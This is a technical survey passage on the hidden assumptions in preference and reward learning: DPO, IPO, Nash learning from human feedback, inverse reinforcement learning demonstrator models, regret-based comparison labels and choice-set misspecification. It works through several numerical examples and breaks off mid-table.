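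DPO removes the separate reward network and the reinforcement learning, but it keeps the reward, expressed as a log-ratio of probabilities, and the Bradley–Terry model. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge the reward in the paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. They also state in the introduction that the method relies on a preference model such as Bradley–Terry, though the abstract doesn't mention it. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as "eliminating the need for explicit reward modeling", which is accurate because the reward modeling that remains is implicit.

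The derivation also assumes that the policy can take the form of π*, whatever the reward. A real language model often can't, because it has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are possible answers. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a small example of what can go wrong. Three answers, A, B and C, have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has one parameter, θ, and gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. Raters prefer A to C, and the model can reflect this only by raising θ, which also makes B, the best answer, less likely.

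The numbers below are for τ = 2 and the extreme case in which every comparison involves the same pair:

| Training data | A | B | C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| Only A against C | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 1.88 |
| Only A against B | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.09 |

In both cases, the raters have the same preferences and follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the data are unlimited. Whether training helps or harms depends only on which pairs someone chose to compare. Gopalan and colleagues point out that two-stage RLHF would have raised the average reward here if its reward model was accurate.

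The effect of a restricted policy class is harder to judge in a model with billions of parameters. Gopalan and colleagues add a correction term for each answer in the data, which lets the method fit rewards that the policy can't express. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% with the correction. We would expect the correction to help if the restricted policy class was harming DPO's results, although the extra variables could also have helped in some other way.

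### Learning without the Bradley–Terry model

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO and RLHF with a Bradley–Terry reward model have the same optimal policy even when people's preferences don't follow that model, provided the best-fitting rewards are finite. Switching to DPO therefore doesn't protect against a wrong Bradley–Terry assumption. The paper's method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), is meant to learn "without relying on the Bradley-Terry modelisation assumption".

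Their main objection to the Bradley–Terry model concerns near-unanimous preferences. If everyone prefers one answer, the model can fit this only with an infinite difference in reward, and DPO pushes the other answer's probability towards zero however strong the penalty is. Small datasets can easily look unanimous by chance. When 80% of people prefer an answer, three raters will all choose it about half the time. RLHF is less affected because in practice the reward model never reaches infinite values.

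IPO maximises the probability that the policy's answer beats an answer drawn from some fixed distribution μ, minus the usual penalty:

maximise P(π preferred to μ) − τ·KL(π‖π_ref).

A probability can't exceed 1, so the penalty always has some effect. If the starting model gives two answers equal probability and the preference between them is unanimous, IPO gives the preferred answer a probability of σ(1/(2τ)), which is 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.99 at τ = 0.1.

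IPO removes the logistic link between rewards and choices, but *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) calls it "preference model free", which is too strong. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define the preference probability as an average over the humans who might be asked, so the method needs a fixed population of annotators. It also still uses a reward. As both they and *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) explain, the IPO objective is ordinary RLHF in which an answer's reward is its average win rate against the answers it is compared with.

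The choice of opponents can change which answer is best, even when raters' preferences stay the same. One of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' examples has four answers. The fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time. The first beats the second 99% of the time but beats the third and fourth only 25% of the time each. If all four are equally common among the opponents, and an answer wins half the time against itself, the fourth has the highest win rate, at 69% against 50% for the first. But if 70% of the opponents are the second answer and 10% are each of the others, the first wins 79% of the time and the fourth only 73%. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows this dependence in a formula for IPO's optimal policy, which includes the sampling distribution and the reference model as well as the preferences.

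The other remaining assumption is coverage. The proof that IPO has a unique solution requires the data to include every answer the reference model might give. An appendix shows that if the data compare only the first two of three answers, they fix the ratio between those two answers' probabilities but leave the third probability free. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 would then fit the data as well as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. This weakens the abstract's claim that the new objective bypasses a flaw of RLHF, the reward model's need to generalise to answers outside its data. No dataset covers every answer a language model might give, so under IPO the policy network has to generalise instead.

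In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) remove the fixed opponent. They train a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They then look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, which is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies. In the example with four answers, this policy always gives the fourth answer, however often each one appears in the data. Because the preference model doesn't give each answer a single score, it can also represent cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Munos and colleagues correctly say that it "does not make any Bradley-Terry assumption".

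"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" uses three answers and three types of people to illustrate the advantage of a Nash policy. Each type has one strict preference and is otherwise indifferent: the first prefers answer 2 to answer 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. If the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, a policy trained to maximise a Bradley–Terry reward with no penalty always gives answer 1. At 40%, 30% and 30%, it always gives answer 2. The Nash policy gives answers 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30 in the first case, and 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 in the second. It changes gradually with the population and gives each type's preferred answer some of the time.

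The equilibrium changes with the population, so somebody has to decide who counts as a randomly chosen person. If the annotators are contractors and the users are not, the equilibrium will reflect the contractors' preferences. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) still states the definition in terms of "a randomly chosen annotator". The method also needs the preference model to be right about whatever pairs of answers the policies produce. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the theoretical analysis treats this model as known. Munos and colleagues argue that an ideal preference model would not depend on how the answers were sampled, but they add that one trained on limited data may still depend on it.

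The experiment on summarising text doesn't establish how much the Nash approach improves on RLHF. The best Nash variant beat an RLHF baseline in 60% of comparisons judged by a larger language model, but Munos and colleagues caution that the two methods relied on different learned models and that the experiment wasn't meant to show that either method is superior.

### The claims side by side

| Claim | Assumption removed | Assumption kept or added | Where the authors state it |
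|---|---|---|---|
| No model of human bias (Shah and colleagues) | A planner fixed in advance | The same bias across tasks, plus near-optimal demonstrators or some known rewards | Body, as numbered assumptions |
| No model of behaviour (Schwarzer and colleagues) | Any explicit planner | Behaviour with known rewards, from the population met later | Abstract and body |
| No rewards (Dong and colleagues) | Numerical rewards as input | In the tests, labels from a hidden reward and an optimal policy | Main text, with details in appendices |
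| No reward model (Rafailov and colleagues) | A separate reward network | Bradley–Terry, and a policy able to represent the optimum | Introduction for Bradley–Terry; the second is implicit in the derivation |
| No Bradley–Terry: IPO (Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues) | A logistic link between reward and choice | A fixed population, a fixed opponent and data covering all answers | Definitions, theorem and appendix |
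| No Bradley–Terry: Nash learning (Munos and colleagues) | A single score per answer and a fixed opponent | A fixed population and an accurate preference model | Body |

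## The assumption that the demonstrator is nearly optimal

Shah and colleagues could learn a person's planner only by starting from a near-optimal one or by knowing some of the rewards. Most work on IRL instead fixes the planner in advance and nearly always assumes it is optimal or close to it. When people do worse than that, the harm from this assumption depends on what "close to optimal" means and on what other information the learner has about the reward.

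### Three models of the demonstrator

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) lists the three most common behavioural models. Q*(s,a) denotes the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

- Optimality: the demonstrator only takes actions with the highest Q*(s,a).
- Boltzmann rationality: the demonstrator takes action a with probability proportional to exp(β·Q*(s,a)).
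- Maximum causal entropy: the demonstrator's policy maximises E[Σ γᵗ(R(sₜ,aₜ,sₜ₊₁) + α·H(π(sₜ)))]. Here H is the entropy of the action probabilities, which is zero for someone who always does the same thing and grows as the probabilities even out, and α sets how much that randomness is worth.

Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy both spread probability over several actions, but the most likely action can differ between them. Suppose a visitor can take a corridor to a single prize worth 1, or enter a hall with ten doors that each lead to a prize worth 0.9. Ignore discounting and set α = β = 1. An optimal visitor always takes the corridor, and a Boltzmann-rational one takes it 52% of the time. A visitor who maximises causal entropy enters the hall 90% of the time, because the choice among ten equal doors adds log 10, or about 2.3, to the hall's value.

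### What each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate consider a learner that has unlimited data but assumes a different model of behaviour from the one the person follows. The learner returns a reward that would produce exactly the observed behaviour if that model were right. They then ask whether this reward has the same optimal policies as the true one and, as a stricter test, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

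| Assumed model | Errors that leave the optimal policies intact | Errors that leave the whole ranking intact |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None, and the ranking is uncertain even without errors |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if every action has some chance and the best actions are the likeliest | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong α |

A learner that assumes optimality treats every action the person takes as the best one, so it builds every mistake into the reward. The Boltzmann model tolerates mistakes much better. The person can make them often and in any pattern, as long as they still take the best action in each state more often than any other. Skalse and Abate place maximum causal entropy somewhere between the two.

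The condition on the Boltzmann model excludes people who usually do the wrong thing in some situation, and also the visitor who likes to have options. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 would see this visitor enter the hall 90% of the time and infer that its prizes are worth 2.2 more than the prize at the end of the corridor. A robot trained on that reward would go to the hall and collect 0.9 instead of 1.

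### A slightly wrong discount factor

None of the three models guarantees the right optimal policies if the learner is wrong about the discount factor or how the environment responds to actions. Skalse and Abate (2023) asked only whether the optimal policies or the ranking were exactly right, and assumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give nearly correct results. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that a nearly correct discount factor does not always give nearly correct results.

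One way to compare rewards is with a distance that is 0 if two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A constant reward is 0.5 away from any reward that distinguishes between policies, and most pairs of rewards are about that far apart. If the assumed discount factor differs even slightly from the demonstrator's, the inferred reward can't be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the demonstrator's true reward unless the candidate rewards are restricted. This matters in practice because estimates of how heavily people discount the future vary widely. The same limit applies to errors about the environment's dynamics.

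The delivery robot from earlier can illustrate the mechanism, which is potential shaping with a mismatched discount factor. Suppose its owner plans with γ = 0.9 and really does have the odd reward in the table: 18 for reaching the charger, −14 for the last leg and 5 for going straight to the depot. A learner that assumes γ = 0.99 could explain the owner's preference for the detour with a reward of 0 for reaching the charger and about 5.45 for the last leg. The two rewards disagree about the route at either discount factor:

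| | Direct route, both rewards | Detour, true reward | Detour, learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 5 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| γ = 0.99 | 5 | 4.14 | 5.4 |

A robot that plans with the learned reward and the learner's discount factor of 0.99 still takes the detour, as its owner would, because the errors in the two cancel out. They stop cancelling if someone corrects the discount factor without relearning the reward. The learned reward would also mislead anyone using it to learn how the owner feels about chargers.

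A smaller error in the discount factor does the same damage only when the rewards are more extreme. If the learner assumed 0.901, the true and learned rewards could still disagree at that factor, but only if the owner's reward were about 370 for reaching the charger and −405 for the last leg. Few owners are likely to have such a reward. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case and that restricting the candidate rewards may again help.

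They also consider small errors in the behaviour itself, which are unavoidable when a learner estimates action probabilities from a sample. In any model where behaviour varies continuously with the reward, including Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy, opposite rewards can produce almost identical behaviour. With β = 1 and coffee worth 0, someone who values tea at 0.01 orders it 50.25% of the time, and someone who values it at −0.01 orders it 49.75% of the time. Confusing these two people would do them very little harm, since both are almost indifferent. But if β is very small, even a strong preference affects behaviour just as little, and the same mistake could do much more harm.

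### When a better model gives a better reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, had already reached a more hopeful conclusion, although they too began with a negative result. They describe the reward by parameters θ, such as the position of a landing pad, and measure reward error as the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters. They measure model error as the KL divergence between the person's action probabilities and those the model predicts.

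Hong and colleagues prove that, for tasks with continuous actions, a tiny error in the model of the person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Given any finite set of demonstrations, they can construct a person who stays arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every state and whose most likely actions are exactly the ones in the data. The learner still gets this person's reward wrong by more than half of the largest possible squared distance. They acknowledge that the construction is contrived. In their simplest example, the person follows the model unless the reward parameter θ is almost zero, in which case the person very strongly prefers actions close to the one the learner recorded. The range of preferred actions is narrow enough to keep the model error small.

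Under two conditions, they can rule such cases out. The first is that a single θ fits the data best. The second, strong log-concavity, requires the log-probability of each action to be a sufficiently curved, single-peaked function of θ. Roughly, once raising a reward has made an action less popular, raising it further can't make the action popular again. Then

expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average model error,

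where c measures the curvature and the average runs over the states the person visits. As the model error falls towards zero, so does the reward error. Hong and colleagues think that many natural biases satisfy the second condition, but they give a simple navigation task that violates it.

They also bound the model error that a wrong discount factor can cause:

average model error ≤ 2·|A|·R_max·|γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)),

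where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward in absolute value, and γ̃ and γ* are the assumed and true factors. This goes to zero as the factors converge, but it can be very loose. With four actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the bound is 400. The divergence can't exceed about 201 in that case, so the bound says nothing until the two factors are closer together.

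The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. In three small grids, Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted or who underestimated the chance of slipping, and the reward error grew less than proportionally with the model error. They then collected games from ten people playing Lunar Lander, in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the pooled games and tested a series of human models that mixed this imitation policy with a near-optimal one. As the share of the imitation policy rose, the error in the inferred pad position fell. This test is favourable because each successive model contained more of the policy it was supposed to predict, whereas real improvements in psychological models may not approach human behaviour so directly.

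Hong and colleagues' results differ from Skalse and Abate's mainly in which rewards the learner may consider. Skalse and Abate's bad cases rely on large rewards that offset each other, and a learner that can assign any reward to any transition can't exclude them. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, only one number was unknown. Moving a landing pad can't have the same effect as potential shaping, so the problem doesn't arise. Their theorem similarly avoids the problem by assuming that one reward fits best, which Skalse and Abate say is false in most real-world cases.

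The two pairs of results also measure error differently. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for tea are almost equal as numbers but rank tea and coffee in opposite orders, so the error is tiny by one measure and as large as possible by the other. A designer who knows that the reward belongs to a small family can reasonably expect a better human model to help, but one who trains a neural network that can reward arbitrary transitions has no guarantee that it will.

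### Misreading a short-sighted person

Irrational behaviour can still be good evidence of a person's reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and random error, and measured how much probability an exact Bayesian learner gave to the true reward. When the learner knew the person's bias and its strength, seven of the eight kinds could be more informative than perfectly rational behaviour. This result uses each bias at its most informative strength, so it doesn't show that a typical bias helps.

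The gain arises because rational people with different rewards often do the same thing. One of Chan and colleagues' examples is a small icy grid with a hole and two rewards. A rational person detours around the hole to reach the larger reward, worth 4, whether the smaller one is worth 1 or nothing. Someone who plans only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth 1 and ignores it if it is worth nothing. A learner that accounts for the five-step horizon can therefore tell the two cases apart from this person's behavior, but not from the rational person's.

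The same short-sightedness causes errors when the learner assumes Boltzmann rationality. In another case on the grid, a person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to the reward at the bottom because the one at the top is farther away than that. A Boltzmann-rational person would be likely to do this only if the bottom reward were not much smaller than the top one, so the learner infers that the person values the two about equally, even if they would much prefer the top one. This person does not meet Skalse and Abate's condition for the Boltzmann model, because the action they usually take is not the best one.

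Chan and colleagues found similar effects in a driving simulator, where the learner had to identify which of four rewards a driver had. The learner could gain at most log 4, or about 1.39, nats of information about the reward. It gained 0.70 nats from a driver who planned three steps ahead, but only 0.004 from one who planned seven. The seven-step driver merged between two cars whatever the reward, while the three-step driver went off the road to overtake if the reward put enough weight on speed.

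In the randomly generated environments, wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed the learner more than any of the biases did when the learner modelled them correctly. A learner that made this mistake would sometimes have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior. A roughly correct model of the bias was often enough, though. A model with the right kind of bias but without its exact strength usually beat the Boltzmann assumption, and so did a model with the wrong form of short-sightedness. The demonstrators were all simulated and had one known bias each, whereas a real person may have several that nobody has identified.

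### Choosing β

The theorem that a wrong β leaves the ranking of policies intact assumes unlimited data from a demonstrator who is Boltzmann-rational. With little data, β also determines how much each choice changes the learner's estimate of the reward. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that setting β too high does more harm than setting it too low.

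Suppose the better of two options is worth 1 more than the other, and the person picks the worse one by mistake. If β = 1, this choice has a probability of 0.27 under the true reward, so the mistake is only weak evidence against that reward. If β = 10, the probability is about 0.00005, and one mistake is nearly enough to rule out the true reward. A learner with a low β draws weaker conclusions from each choice, so mistakes mislead it less.

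Ghosal and colleagues tested this on simulated navigation tasks with only five pieces of feedback per reward. They compared a default β of 1 with a value fitted to earlier feedback on rewards that the learner already knew. When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted value led to much better decisions and did about as well as the true one. It also helped with short-sighted people and with people who cared mostly about the most intense moments of an experience, but it didn't help with optimists. For some strengths of optimism, no reward made the Boltzmann model fit well. For extreme short-sightedness, the model fitted about equally well for every reward, so a good fit didn't show that the learner had found the right one.

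A study with seven people produced similar results. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards, using deliberately slippery controls for the demonstrations. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. This calibration assumes that people pursue an assigned reward as reliably as their own goals. Ghosal and colleagues say finding β without it is an open problem.

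Even with plenty of data, β matters once the robot has to weigh the learned reward against something whose size it already knows. Suppose a person picks tea over coffee 73% of the time, but tea costs the robot an extra 0.5, in the same units as the reward, because it is on another floor:

| Assumed β | Inferred advantage of tea | Advantage after the cost | Robot brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Tea |
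| 10 | 0.1 | −0.4 | Coffee |

Setting β low isn't a safe default here, because assuming β is 1 when it is really 10 loses 0.4 per drink, almost as much as the 0.5 lost by assuming it is 10 when it is really 1.

### Remedies and their own assumptions

One response, proposed by Laidlaw and Dragan in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), is to apply the Boltzmann rule to whole policies instead of separate actions. A policy's prior probability then grows exponentially with its expected return. If a cook takes the long way round a counter, the ordinary rule treats this as a random error that the cook is no more likely to repeat. Laidlaw and Dragan's model instead treats the error as evidence that the cook's policy is to go that way, and adjusts its predictions for the rest of the session.

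The method allows for consistent mistakes, but it assumes that the person keeps the same policy throughout and that habits are rarer the more reward they lose. It predicts a person's behavior from a reward that the designer supplies. Using it to infer an unknown reward would raise the question again of whether an odd habit is a mistake or a preference.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the choice rule with a declared limit, ε, on how far each demonstrator's return can fall short of the best possible. For each demonstrator, the method keeps every reward under which the shortfall is within that limit. It then intersects these sets, so adding a demonstrator can remove candidate rewards but never restore them. If the demonstrators together cover enough of the task, the remaining rewards can all favour the optimal policy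 even though nobody demonstrated it.

In one test, each of 20 demonstrators knew how to use only one of 20 portals in a grid. Kim and colleagues measured how far, under the learned reward, the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this gap shrank from 0.389 to 0.043, while the gap for a maximum-entropy baseline barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. In a second test, a language model learned from five programs that could each use one arithmetic tool. A correct answer received a higher learned score than a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, against 32% for the baseline. The artificial demonstrators had exactly the complementary skills the theory requires. At least in the grid, the baseline also used a fixed rationality coefficient of 1, so some of its disadvantage there may come from a poor choice of coefficient.

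Kim and colleagues call the approach "model-free", but ε is itself an assumption about people. If it is too small, the set excludes the true reward, and if it is too large, the set barely narrows down what the reward could be. It is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, since a small enough ε rules out the possibility that the tea drinker is anti-rational by limiting how badly she can be doing. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning ε on validation performance when it is unknown, but validation also requires an independent way to tell good behaviour from bad. The set also always contains a constant reward, under which everyone is optimal. To avoid choosing it, their method picks the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a baseline policy, which is assumed to be much worse.

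*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) models how far ahead people look. The method trains several policies on one shared reward. Each policy adds up rewards over a fixed number of steps, called its depth, and uses a learned estimate for everything later. A separate network weights the policies according to the current state, so the method can represent a pedestrian who plans further ahead on the pavement than in front of a car. The method assumes that the reward is the same at every depth, that the designer's list of depths is adequate and that the state determines how far ahead someone looks.

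They tested the model on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway. It correctly predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions and 71.8% of the drivers', compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. Directly imitating people without learning a reward did better still, at 68.9% and 79.4%. There was some evidence that the inferred depths reflect real differences between people. Pedestrians whose inferred depth varied less tended to report more anxiety, but the correlation was only −0.30, and it weakened to −0.23 and lost statistical significance after controlling for their task scores.

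A method can predict actions better without inferring a better reward, as Shah and colleagues showed with their grids. Kim, Jeong and colleagues compared their learned reward with the standard method's. For the pedestrians, the two rewards correlated at about 0.75, while two training runs of the same method correlated at 0.80 to 0.85. For the highway drivers, the figures were about 0.86 and 0.83 to 0.88, so replacing unlimited foresight with a more realistic model changed the reward about as much as retraining did. The experiment didn't compare either reward with a known true one, so it can't distinguish whether the old assumption had done little harm to the reward or both methods share an error.

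## Assumptions about how a comparison label is produced

Learning from comparisons requires assumptions about the rater, even though it seems to avoid assuming a nearly optimal demonstrator, since the rater doesn't have to perform the task. A label records only which of two clips the rater picked, so designers have to assume what the rater was judging, which alternatives the rater had in mind and whose preferences the label represents. They usually assume that the rater compares the total rewards of the two clips on the screen and answers as any other rater would.

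### Judging rewards or judging decisions

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, use the term partial return for the sum of the rewards within a clip:

partial return = r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁.

Christiano and colleagues, and most researchers since, assume that raters tend to choose the clip with the higher partial return. Knox and colleagues propose that raters judge a clip by its regret, which is how much the behaviour in it reduces the best return still available. Without discounting or chance events,

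regret = V*(s₀) − (r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁ + V*(sₙ)),

where s₀ and sₙ are the clip's first and last states and V*(s) is the highest expected return from state s. Either quantity can go into the Bradley–Terry formula, with the sign of regret reversed because less regret is better.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with a task in which every step costs 1 until the agent reaches a goal. To put numbers on it, suppose that two clips start five steps from the goal:

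| Clip | Partial return | V* at the start | V* at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | −2 | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| Two steps away from it | −2 | −5 | −7 | 4 |

A rater is equally likely to pick either clip under the partial-return model, but picks the first clip 98% of the time under the regret model. The regret model's prediction seems much closer to what a person would do.

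When chance affects the outcome, Knox and colleagues define regret as the sum of V*(s) − Q*(s,a) over the steps of the clip. Each term is the negative of the optimal advantage, so Dong and colleagues' program labelled single steps according to the regret model. Regret defined this way measures how good the decisions were, regardless of luck. A clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but it still has positive regret if the ticket was a bad bet. The regret model also brings back a version of the near-optimality assumption, because it requires raters to recognise good behaviour.

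Knox and colleagues tested both models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants learned a game in which a van crosses a grid, gaining 50 for reaching its destination and losing 50 for hitting a sheep and a little for most moves. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers excluded anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The regret model predicted these best, with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. But the regret model gave people's actual answers a probability of only about 57%, and partial return about 54%, so neither predicted individual answers well.

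With 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often than the partial-return model, and both always did with about 180 or more. But Knox and colleagues had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the partial-return model, and without those pairs that model produced policies worse than acting at random.

### What partial return cannot identify

Knox and colleagues also study the case where raters follow the regret model and the learner has unlimited labels for every possible pair of clips. They prove that the model is then identifiable, in the sense that any reward that best fits the labels has the same optimal policies as the true reward. The clips with zero regret are exactly those that contain only optimal actions, so the learner can tell from the labels which actions are optimal. The result holds even if raters never make mistakes and the learner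 doesn't know the discount factor.

The partial-return model lacks this guarantee. It can fail, for example, when raters always pick the clip with the higher partial return. Suppose a safe action gives 0, and a risky one gives either a prize or −10 with equal probability. Raters will prefer winning the prize to the safe outcome, and the safe outcome to losing, whether the prize is worth 9 or 11, even though the risky action is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10. If raters make more mistakes when the difference in return is small, a learner can infer the size of the prize from their error rates, so the partial-return model needs noisy raters in this case.

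Another problem affects tasks whose length depends on what the agent does. Adding 2 to the reward for every step doesn't change the difference in partial return between two clips of equal length, so it doesn't affect the labels. In the task above, however, it changes the reward for each step from -1 to 1, and the best policy is then never to reach the goal. Knox and colleagues suggest this may be partly why researchers, including Christiano and colleagues, often make all episodes the same length.

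When clips are only one step long, as in most language-model training, the partial return is a single reward, and the discount factor has no effect on it. The labels therefore can't show how much the rater cares about later steps, even though the discount factor can change which policy is best.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If raters' preferences follow regret but the learner assumes they follow partial return, the learner fits the wrong quantity. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that the network then approximates the optimal advantage function, although the designer treats its output as a reward.

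Mistaking the optimal advantage for a reward does not harm the policy if the fit is perfect. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0, and all the others have less, so an agent can act optimally by taking the highest-scoring action at each step, whatever the discount factor. In the goal task, the optimal advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away from it, so an agent that maximises the sum still takes the shortest route. Using the advantage as a reward is a case of potential shaping, with V* as the potential. It can speed up learning, because each action's immediate score already includes its long-term consequences.

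A learned approximation can cause more problems. Suppose it is 1.5 too high everywhere, an error that comparisons of equal-length clips can't detect. A step towards the goal then earns 1.5 and a step away earns −0.5. Walking back and forth earns 1 every two steps, so an agent that doesn't discount future rewards would do that forever. Picking the highest-scoring action at each step would still lead to the goal, because adding a constant doesn't change which action scores highest.

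Knox and colleagues compared these two uses of the learned function in 1,080 runs on small grids, with labels from a program that followed the regret model. Performance differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, which use did better depended, as they had predicted, on whether the agent could earn a positive total by going round in a loop. Letting clips continue after the task has ended, with zero reward for every further step, helps to fix the constant, but not completely. The study plausibly explains why the partial-return assumption works so often in practice, but Knox and colleagues warn against relying on it, because the learned function often makes the agent seek or avoid the end of the task for no good reason.

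For language models, their analysis changes the interpretation of RLHF more than the procedure. Developers who apply RLHF to conversations often optimise each reply as if nothing came after it, which is hard to justify if the reward model's score is the reward for a single turn. If the score is an optimal advantage, it already takes later turns into account, so developers can use the same code without assuming that later turns don't matter. This interpretation holds only if raters judged how each reply would affect the rest of the conversation.

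### Training people to fit the model

A designer can try to change how people answer instead of changing the model to fit them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in the van game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, revised 2026). They randomly assigned participants to a control group or to a group steered towards a particular preference model. All participants first learned the game's reward function, so the aim was to change how they turned rewards into answers without changing the rewards.

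In one experiment, with about 40 people per group, the screen showed the partial return or regret of each clip. In others, with 9 or 10 people per group, participants either practised calculating one of these quantities or saw a different question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", some saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and others "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table gives the percentage of answers that agreed with a noise-free version of the target model, and how the learned reward compared with the control group's:

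| Intervention | Target | Control | Steered | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the quantity | Partial return | 48.6 | 75.3 | Better |
| Show the quantity | Regret | 55.9 | 75.8 | Better |
| Train in the same game | Partial return | 53.7 | 75.5 | Worse |
| Train in the same game | Regret | 68.8 | 75.4 | Better |
| Train, then label another game | Partial return | 60.0 | 86.3 | Better |
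| Train, then label another game | Regret | 72.9 | 72.6 | Better |
| Change the question | Partial return | 54.8 | 65.2 | Better |
| Change the question | Regret | 69.9 | 68.7 | Better |

In every control group, people's preferences matched the regret model more often than the partial return model, which supports the earlier finding. Steering people towards partial return had a large effect, partly because their preferences started further from it. Training in regret did not carry over to a new game, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the calculation tired people out. In another experiment, with random outcomes, the researchers reused the question about decision-making and added a new one, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" Neither question significantly increased agreement with the model it was meant to encourage.

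In the same-game experiment, people who learned to judge by partial return used it much more often, but the algorithm that assumes partial return learned a worse reward from their labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the unknown constant. They had built the clips from random actions, so the data lacked the comparisons between finished and unfinished journeys needed to determine it. When they added 50 such comparisons, labelled by a program with access to the true reward, the algorithm produced near-optimal policies more often. So even when raters follow the assumed model, their labels are not enough if the chosen pairs can't identify the reward under that model.

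The evidence on learned rewards is weaker than the evidence on how people answered. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged the rewards from performance curves without a statistical test. In two of the regret experiments, the reward improved but agreement with the model didn't, so something else, possibly chance, must explain the improvement. The training would also be harder to use outside a game, because researchers can't teach raters to add up rewards that nobody has written down. Rewording the question is much easier, and the results suggest that even this can change what the labels mean.

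### Which options the person was choosing from

A label also depends on the options the person chose from. Jeon and colleagues' framework treats feedback as a choice from a set of options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) examines what happens when the learner has the wrong set. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet infers that she likes flashy packaging and paying more.

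More data can make this error worse. Suppose the robot is comparing two hypotheses, that she values the cheap packet at 1 more than the flashy one or at 1 less. With β = 1, the probability that she buys the flashy packet is 27% under the first hypothesis and 73% under the second, so each purchase of the flashy packet multiplies the odds in favour of the second by about 2.7. After ten trips, the odds have grown by a factor of about 22,000, although she never saw the cheap packet and her purchases carry no information about which packet she prefers.

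Freedman and colleagues simulated people who gave demonstrations in grids containing lava and a goal worth 2. They measured how much return the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's true options. The results depended on whether the best option was available to the person, and on how the robot's assumed set differed from the true one:

| Best option | Robot's assumed set | Mean return lost |
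|---|---|---|
| In both sets | Smaller than the person's | 0.04 |
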